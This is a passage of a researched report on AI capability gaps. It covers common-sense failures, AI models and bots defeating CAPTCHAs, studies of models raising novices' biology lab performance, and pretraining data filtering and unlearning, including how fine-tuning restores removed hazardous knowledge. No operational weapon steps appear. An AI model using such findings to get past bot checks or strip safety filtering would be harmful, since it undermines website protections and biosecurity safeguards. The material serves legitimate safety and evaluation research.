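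Opper, a company that provides access to many models, tested this more systematically. Its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model without further instructions and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose to drive. The tester, felix089, then asked each model ten more times and reported the results in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. Just five of the 11 were right every time, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. In a later Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still said to walk and 12 said to drive. These models date from early 2026 or before, so we can't infer from the results how the best models of late 2026 would answer.

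The failure fits the idea that people leave the obvious unsaid. Writers often recommend walking for short trips, but hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. AI researchers have long called a general form of this difficulty the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything an action depends on. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other, and so on without end.

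The question has weaknesses as a measure of common sense, though. Opper also put it to 10,000 people, and roughly 30 percent chose walking. Some probably answered carelessly, but not everybody finds the question easy. The wording also suggests that walking is a sensible option, which it would be if the car were already at the car wash. When one user added that the dirty car was parked in the driveway, two Claude models that had failed all ten of Opper's repeat runs answered correctly. A single informal try is weak evidence, but it suggests that these models knew the car has to be at the car wash and didn't apply that knowledge to the original wording. The failure would then be due more to poor prompting than to missing knowledge.

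### Did anyone test the paradox?

Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks, rated by how hard they are for people and for machines. Some tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. If each of the four groups had 100 tasks, difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for machines across all 400, but the 200 tasks in the two groups that interest researchers would fit the paradox perfectly.

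The cases above were all selected in this way. Safar designed ClockBench to be easy for people and hard for AI, the makers of ARC-AGI-3 looked for games that people could solve and models couldn't, and the car wash question spread because chatbots got it wrong. Such tests can measure how large a particular hole is, but not how common holes are or whether they mostly occur in tasks that people find easy. People also stop citing a hole once it closes. Narayanan notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

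Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. One of Moravec's examples of easy reasoning was STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s for problems such as stacking blocks. Such programs worked only in closed domains with a complete set of rules, because reasoning about the real world requires common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning may not be a separate, easy skill. The car wash question supports this point. Comparing a 50-meter walk with a 50-meter drive is simple, but the models went wrong because they didn't account for the purpose of the trip.

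The sampling objection is convincing, but it doesn't prove the paradox false, since a fair sample might still show a similar pattern. Current evidence from robotics is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, as Moravec would have expected. But driving also depends heavily on perception and movement, and Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in 2025.

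The sampling problem matters most when people use the paradox to make predictions. Narayanan warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, because people assume that a hard problem will stay hard for a long time. Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough in object recognition already existed when Moravec's book came out, but researchers mainly lacked the hardware to run them. Decades of slow progress gave little warning of the sudden improvement. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to at least 62.7 percent in less than a year.

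## Tests that use machine weaknesses to keep bots out

For more than twenty years, website owners have kept out bots, which are programs that pose as users, by setting tasks that people find easy and computers find hard. Without such a barrier, bots open email accounts by the thousand, buy up tickets and post spam. The usual test is a CAPTCHA, in which the user might type a distorted word or click every photo in a grid that shows a bus. The early tests relied on a weakness in computer vision rather than in language models, but that weakness was also accidental. Attackers have tried to get past these tests from the start, so there is a long record of how well such a barrier holds.

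### Either the test works or somebody solves a hard problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA* (2003). One of their examples is a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. The MIT program won narrowly, by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

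"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass and current programs can't. Any program that often passes must also be usable to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard, such as reading distorted text. The paper calls this a win-win situation because either no program passes and the website can tell people from bots, or a program does pass and somebody has solved a useful problem in AI.

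The test's code must be public, and only the random choices behind each puzzle stay secret. If the test relied on a secret list of questions, an attacker could steal the list and pass without advancing AI.

Von Ahn and colleagues did not expect any particular test to last. They write that nobody can prove that no program could pass, because the human brain is itself a program that does. They also note that most AI problems that researchers have stated precisely and publicized, such as chess, have eventually been solved. They considered this acceptable because a CAPTCHA only has to work when somebody takes it. A program written next year can't pass a test given this year, and the website can switch to another problem.

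A small difference in skill is enough if the website repeats the test. Suppose it gives three puzzles and lets the visitor miss one. With s for the chance of solving a single puzzle, the chance of getting in is

3s²(1 − s) + s³

If a website admits anyone who solves at least two of three puzzles, a person who solves 95 percent of such puzzles gets in 99.3 percent of the time, and a program that solves 10 percent gets in 2.8 percent of the time. Using more puzzles separates the two further, but if the difference in skill halves, the website needs about four times as many puzzles to tell them apart as reliably. If the program is better than the person, using more puzzles favours the program.

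The win-win argument also leaves out a third possibility, in which attackers get in by paying people to solve the tests and no one solves an AI problem.

### Distorted text and picture grids

Mori and Malik published an attack on one distorted-text test in 2003, but website owners could keep changing the distortion, and this kind of test stayed in wide use for about a decade. In December 2013, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that their system could read the hardest text puzzles in reCAPTCHA, the company's CAPTCHA service, with 99.8 percent accuracy. They had developed the system to read house numbers in street photos.

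Google had already begun to replace the text in its test with pictures in 2012, and it introduced reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014 (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023, *Dazed & Confused*). In this version, visitors tick a box while Google checks their behaviour in the background, and those who fail get a picture grid. By 2016, researchers had beaten both the behaviour check and the picture grid.

Early programs solved 68 to 71 percent of Google's picture challenges. Google made the challenges harder, but *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that solved 83.25 percent of the new ones, at about 20 seconds each. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports a success rate of 100 percent.

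The program reached the last figure despite making mistakes. Its picture classifier named the right object 82.4 percent of the time, and a visitor who fails a challenge gets another. People also fail challenges, and Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between how many challenges people and the program needed. In one experiment, the program got through 20 times and then received about 200 challenges in a row without getting in, although the pictures had not become harder. Google's system had most likely detected that the same visitor kept coming back.

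Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 tests of the kinds then in use. They compared the results with the best published ones for bots:

| Test | People, seconds | People, percent correct | Bots, seconds | Bots, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84 | under 1 | 99.8 |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85 | 1.4 | 100 |
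| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81 | 17.5 | 85 |
| hCAPTCHA pictures | 18–32 | 71–81 | 14.9 | 98 |

For distorted text, the figure for people is how often two of them typed the same answer, which rises to 73–93 percent if capitalization is ignored. The figures for bots come from separate studies, some of which used older versions of the tests, so the exact differences mean little. Still, bots were more accurate than people on all four tests. At the accuracies reported for reCAPTCHA pictures, requiring at least two correct answers out of three would let in 90.5 percent of people and 93.9 percent of bots.

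### Puzzles that need clicking and dragging

Designers then turned to puzzles that combine vision with reasoning and action, such as swapping two squares to complete a row. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested models on 20 types of modern puzzle, leaving out distorted text and simple picture grids because basic programs could already solve them. People scored 93.3 percent. The best models scored about 40 percent, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026).

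This advantage lasted less than a year. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models solved one of the standard puzzles 100 percent of the time and a harder one, Bingo, 80 to 90 percent. They proposed 27 new types of puzzle that depend on things like motion, shadows and dragging objects into place. People scored 98.8 percent on these, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 5.9 percent.

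These puzzles were new, though, and Liu and colleagues had picked them to be hard for models, keeping a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30 percent of the samples and people solved more than 90 percent. They also argue that the cost of running the models would make attacks unaffordable, since testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122. Its scores suggest that it solved eight of 135 puzzles, or about $390 per success. But Gemini 3 Flash, which cost $6.50 to test, apparently solved 14 of 519, or one for every 46 cents. An attacker with a cheap model and unlimited attempts would get in, so the barrier also depends on the website limiting attempts.

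*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on ten other types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of the puzzles on average, including all the distorted-text ones, and 62 percent of a harder set. GPT-5.4 solved 70 percent of the ordinary set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74 percent.

Reports from later in the year conflict. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes an Anthropic document in which a CAPTCHA stumped one of the company's most powerful Claude models. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images for so long that the test expired. The security researcher Bruce Schneier discusses this case in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), but he had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a game made of such tests. Neither case shows how often models succeed.

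A program that fails a test today may learn to pass it. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a study of a system that improves with each puzzle it attempts and solved 85.4 percent of puzzles across 16 types. The researchers simulated a year in which the website changed its images every month to defeat the system, and the system recovered after each change.

### From skill to behaviour and identity

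Google's newest version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle. It scores how a visitor interacts with the site, and the site's owner can restrict visitors whose score is too low. Even version 2 depends heavily on cookies and browsing history, according to Plesner and colleagues, and it also checks device details such as screen resolution. These checks would work just as well if bots could see perfectly. They depend on how hard it is to fake a normal user's history, and bots' 100 percent success rate on the checkbox shows that attackers can do it.

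Song and colleagues tested a related check on eight of their puzzle types, accepting a correct answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it also fitted the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 percent to 23.8 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45 percent. The drop is large, but it is still a skill gap. Developers have had little reason so far to teach models to drag a puzzle piece the way a person does, and the checks were simpler than those on real websites.

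Checking identity works even if machines are as good as people at the test tasks. When Searles, Prapty and Tsudik studied how people solve reCAPTCHA, they made everyone log in with a university account first, rather than relying on the CAPTCHA to ensure that their subjects were human.

### Catching a chatbot with one question

Picture tests don't work in a text chat or on the phone. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes asking a single question that is easy for people and hard for language models. In one example, the user has to respell "peach" by replacing p with m, e with a, a with n, c with g and h with o. The answer is "mango", but GPT-3.5 wrote "mnong".

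Ten people answered ten questions of each kind. They had 10 seconds per question, or 30 seconds for the random edits and the drawings. The table compares them with GPT-4, which answered directly, reasoned step by step, or wrote a program when told to. Scores are percentages.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | With reasoning | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string of 30 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 100 |
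| Respell a word by a substitution rule | 100 | 8 | 56 | 100 |
| Make random edits to a string of digits | 100 | 6 | 13 | 100 |
| Count the islands on a small map | 100 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
| Pick out drawings made of characters | 100 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

People do far better than the bare model, but the last column shows that four of the five tasks stopped working as tests once the model wrote code, which undermines the proposal. Wang and colleagues note that a person had to tell GPT-4 to write code, and they expected that later models might recognize on their own when a task needs it.

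Another proposed test uses questions that bots can answer but people usually can't, such as the product of two four-digit numbers. GPT-4 came within 10 percent of the right answer 99 percent of the time, while people did so 2 percent of the time. But a bot can pass this test by saying "I don't know", so it catches only bots that haven't been told to hide their ability.

Later models do much better on similar tasks even without code. In tests by Hou and colleagues, GPT-5 got nearly all the sequence conversions right, and these also involve substituting letters by a fixed rule. It still made mistakes in most of the ciphers, but those texts were much longer than one word. Counting islands requires finding connected shapes on a grid, as do many of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which the best models now nearly always solve. There is less evidence about drawings made of characters. Wang and colleagues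 found that GPT-4o, which can process images, could do only the simplest task of this kind.

A strict time limit might still catch a model that reasons at length, but not one that runs a short program. A letter-counting question would also still expose some products over the phone, such as the voice assistant that miscounted the e's in "seventeen". But attackers can choose which model to use, so the question has to defeat the best system available to them.

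### Who removed the weakness and who paid for the test

The weakness behind each CAPTCHA was public, as von Ahn and colleagues required. Attackers can also see from any working test exactly what their programs have to learn. People who took reCAPTCHA tests helped to remove the weakness, because the service was designed to reuse their answers as labels for training machine learning systems. Plesner and colleagues mention the suspicion that Google used reCAPTCHA's many traffic pictures to help train self-driving cars.

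Companies could also make money by removing the weakness, as could people who wanted fake accounts or tickets. Map companies want software that can read house numbers, and driverless car companies want software that can recognize crosswalks. As the win-win argument predicted, useful problems got solved, but the companies that needed better vision software gained while the websites lost their barrier against bots.

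Websites kept using these tests long after programs could pass them, and in 2023 more than 13 million still had reCAPTCHA. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people had spent at least 819 million hours on version 2, worth $6.1 billion in wages, and conclude that it has "an immense cost and no security". The estimate is rough because it assumes 100 million users a day since 2010. "No security" also seems too strong, because a test can still stop a simple bot that has no solver.

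These tests burden some people more than others. Von Ahn and colleagues warned that colour-blind people might fail tests that depend on colour. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about four seconds longer than a 25-year-old. Scoring users' behaviour removes the need for puzzles but can lock out people whose browsing history doesn't look human enough.

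People who can't see the pictures have to use a recording of spoken letters or words instead. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues cite two studies, from 2009 and 2010, in which people got only 31 to 43 percent of such audio tests right. Plesner and colleagues cite a program that got up to 71 percent right. The recordings differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the tests were clearly hard for people, and programs could solve them. Because of such attacks, reCAPTCHA limits how many audio tests any user can solve, including blind users.

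## Hands-on laboratory skill as an assumed barrier

Some assessments of AI risk have assumed that language models could not help with biological weapons, because laboratory work depends on practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. On this view, a model trained on text could not teach much of that skill to a beginner. As in Moravec's paradox, the assumption is that models will master textbook biology long before they can help with work done by hand and eye.

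### Skill that people seldom write down

Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) describes three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. A model might pick up some weak tacit knowledge from forums and lab notes, but somatic knowledge is hard to convey in any text.

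Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that hands-on skill is a serious barrier. The individual steps of biological work are not hard to understand, but each takes dozens of small judgements that people learn from repetition, mentors and mistakes. A beginner working alone might need weeks to find out why an experiment failed. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme also has to fit many stages of work together, and argues that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down.

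Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner would need for each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
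| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

They accept that the last of these is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, which many students acquire. The scientists base their estimates on their own experience, not on measurements. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, though one success in chemistry is weak evidence of how often beginners would succeed in biology.

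### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and others published in 2025, covers what to do when practical laboratory work goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, of which 172 require images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Low scores are therefore normal. Experts who could look up anything, but not ask a colleague or a language model, averaged 22.2 percent.

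METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This counts against the barrier argument, because experts are supposed to learn troubleshooting only through years of practice. Perhaps much of that skill was weak tacit knowledge, and the models had found it in text or worked it out from general principles. But the test gives the model a clear description of the problem, which a beginner in a laboratory may not be able to provide.

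Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people without training could use this ability. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between tasks with several leading models and tasks with only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 27.7 percent with the models, which was higher than the experts' score, and 5.1 percent with only the internet. On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with help.

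Zhang and colleagues also had 47 people with a scientific background do longer computer tasks. They summarize the whole study by saying that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, making it about three and a half times as high.

In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34 percent with a model, which is 3.4 times as likely. If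 half had succeeded, it would mean 82 percent. The gain is large in either case, but it concerns written procedures, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that nobody in the comparison had to carry one out.

### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested laboratory work in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day experiment. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about one time in four. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt. The paper gives the internet group's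 total as three, but its own counts add up to two. Experts also helped when people got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1 with its research mode.

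The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and the staff judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

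| Percentage who succeeded | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Growing cells | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7 | 62.5 |

In the main result, shown in the first row, four people out of 77 succeeded, against five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore good evidence against the large gain they had planned for, but weak evidence against a modest one.

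Other parts of the data suggest a modest gain. The difference in success at growing cells was statistically significant only among regular attendees, but the group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people with models than without reached the step. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

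Hands-on skill was also less of a barrier than people had expected. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Beginners usually learn both from a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video apparently conveys some of what text leaves out. People did much worse at a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, a step that needs no manual skill and on which the models often gave wrong advice.

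In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from this task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which made it look as if manual skill was holding the rest back. But many had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41 percent.

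People who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general. If so, the others would have done worse than 41 percent even with perfect advice. Still, the reanalysis is strong evidence that bad advice, rather than a lack of manual skill, caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better.

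AISI has reported more success. According to its report, as quoted in Transformer, novices in internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This result is hard to compare with the Cambridge trial without published numbers or a description of the tasks.

### Why good answers did not produce good results

The virology test measures what a model can do when an expert writes the question, while a trial measures what a beginner achieves with the model's help. The trial's result therefore also depends on whether the beginner asks the right question, recognizes a wrong answer and can carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of models because they can do all three.

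Small errors also add up over a long task. Suppose an experiment requires 20 decisions and the model's advice is right 90 percent of the time. Someone who follows all of it without noticing any mistakes gets every decision right in

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent of attempts. A score of 90 percent would be outstanding on a test. In the trial, people could try again as often as they liked, but this helps only if they can work out what went wrong.

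Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped. More practice could improve results, but people who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

A trial like this could overstate or understate the danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so their work was easier than a real attempt would be. But somebody with bad intentions could practise for longer than eight weeks, use newer models or already have some training. CSIS argues that the same model can pose very different risks depending on the skills and equipment its user already has.

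Models still have trouble with some of the judgement that experts learn through experience. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints closed this gap, which showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. The gap therefore gives little protection against a user who knows enough to supply the hint.

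### How risk assessments changed

In January 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students plan a biological threat. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The study scored written answers and did not test laboratory skill. According to METR, companies could until recently also cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as a reason to think the risk was low. The need for manual skill was then an additional barrier beyond the models' weakness in biology, which still seemed to limit the risk.

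The first barrier failed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran longer trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found a notable gain in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in May 2025, a month before the Cambridge trial began. Anthropic therefore did not wait for a large trial to establish how much protection the second barrier provided.

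By 2026, assessments were paying more attention to trained users and to the limits of written tests. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model with biologists who had doctorates, and their plans scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, though even the best plan had flaws. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives a score on the virology test but cautions that the test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry misuse through to the end. (Some developers have also begun to filter biology texts out of the training data.)

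METR reports that the Cambridge trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the result and each other's answers. The respondents thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from models.

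METR's post, by one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since safeguards take months to develop. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. No trial of beginners in a laboratory appears to have replaced it by early December 2026, so the best evidence still concerns models from mid-2025. Those models were much better at answering questions than at helping beginners finish experiments. Part of that gap came from mistakes that newer models no longer make, and only another trial can establish how much of it remains.

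## Removing a subject from the training data on purpose

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, can search the training data for text about it and remove what turns up before training begins. This is called pretraining data filtering. It creates the same kind of hole that occurs by accident when facts are rare in the training data, but the developer chooses what is missing.

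Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can switch off such safeguards and train the model further. The usefulness of filtering therefore depends mainly on how much further training it takes to teach the model the removed subject.

### A filter for hazardous biology

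*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage checks each document for technical terms from a list of about 6,000, according to a summary of the same name by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and about 92 percent of the pretraining documents did. A small classifier then judges the rest by their content. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

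The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. To measure hazardous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Models can guess many of these answers, since always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a second version of the test, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filter also lowered scores, but by less than the best methods applied after training. Scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't drop.

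O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on texts about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards withstood, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts, which may be harder to get than the computation. The texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

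The filter did not help when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in front of each. The filtered models did well, like the unfiltered model, because the filter had removed facts but left the ability to read. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

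Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also tried filtering, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut the model's margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent. If chance were 25 percent and the unfiltered model scored 55 percent, the filtered one would score about 45 percent. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models scored at chance level, though the tests differed.

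### Filtering single tokens

Removing every page that contains a dangerous sentence also removes the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

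Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with placeholders. The model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores dropped slightly, and their scores in more distant subjects didn't drop.

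The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger model also learns many things specific to the subject, which a filtered model misses.

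### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another approach lets the model read everything but controls where it stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

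The method tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabelled texts about it also change mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount.

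Roland and colleagues built a model with a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. A company could switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. With data filtering, the company would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects.

These methods require developers to change how they train the model, while filtering changes only the data. The Wikipedia model also needed about 5 percent more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

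### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal representations of the unwanted subject become random while those of other subjects stay the same. This takes much less compute than training a new model, and at first it can lower performance on the subject even more than a filter does.

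Fine-tuning has usually restored the removed knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU relearned biology after 13 million tokens of fine-tuning on the subject. Relearning took 85 million tokens after filtering out biology alone, and 92 million after removing the reserved weights. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed another unlearning method.

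O'Brien and colleagues provide good evidence of why this happens. They fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text chosen without regard to hazardous biology. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject, but a model that had received a safeguard after training quickly regained it. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught it the subject, so the knowledge must have remained in its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists unlearning that resists retraining as a research priority.

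In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with something like unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

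| Weights (millions) | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
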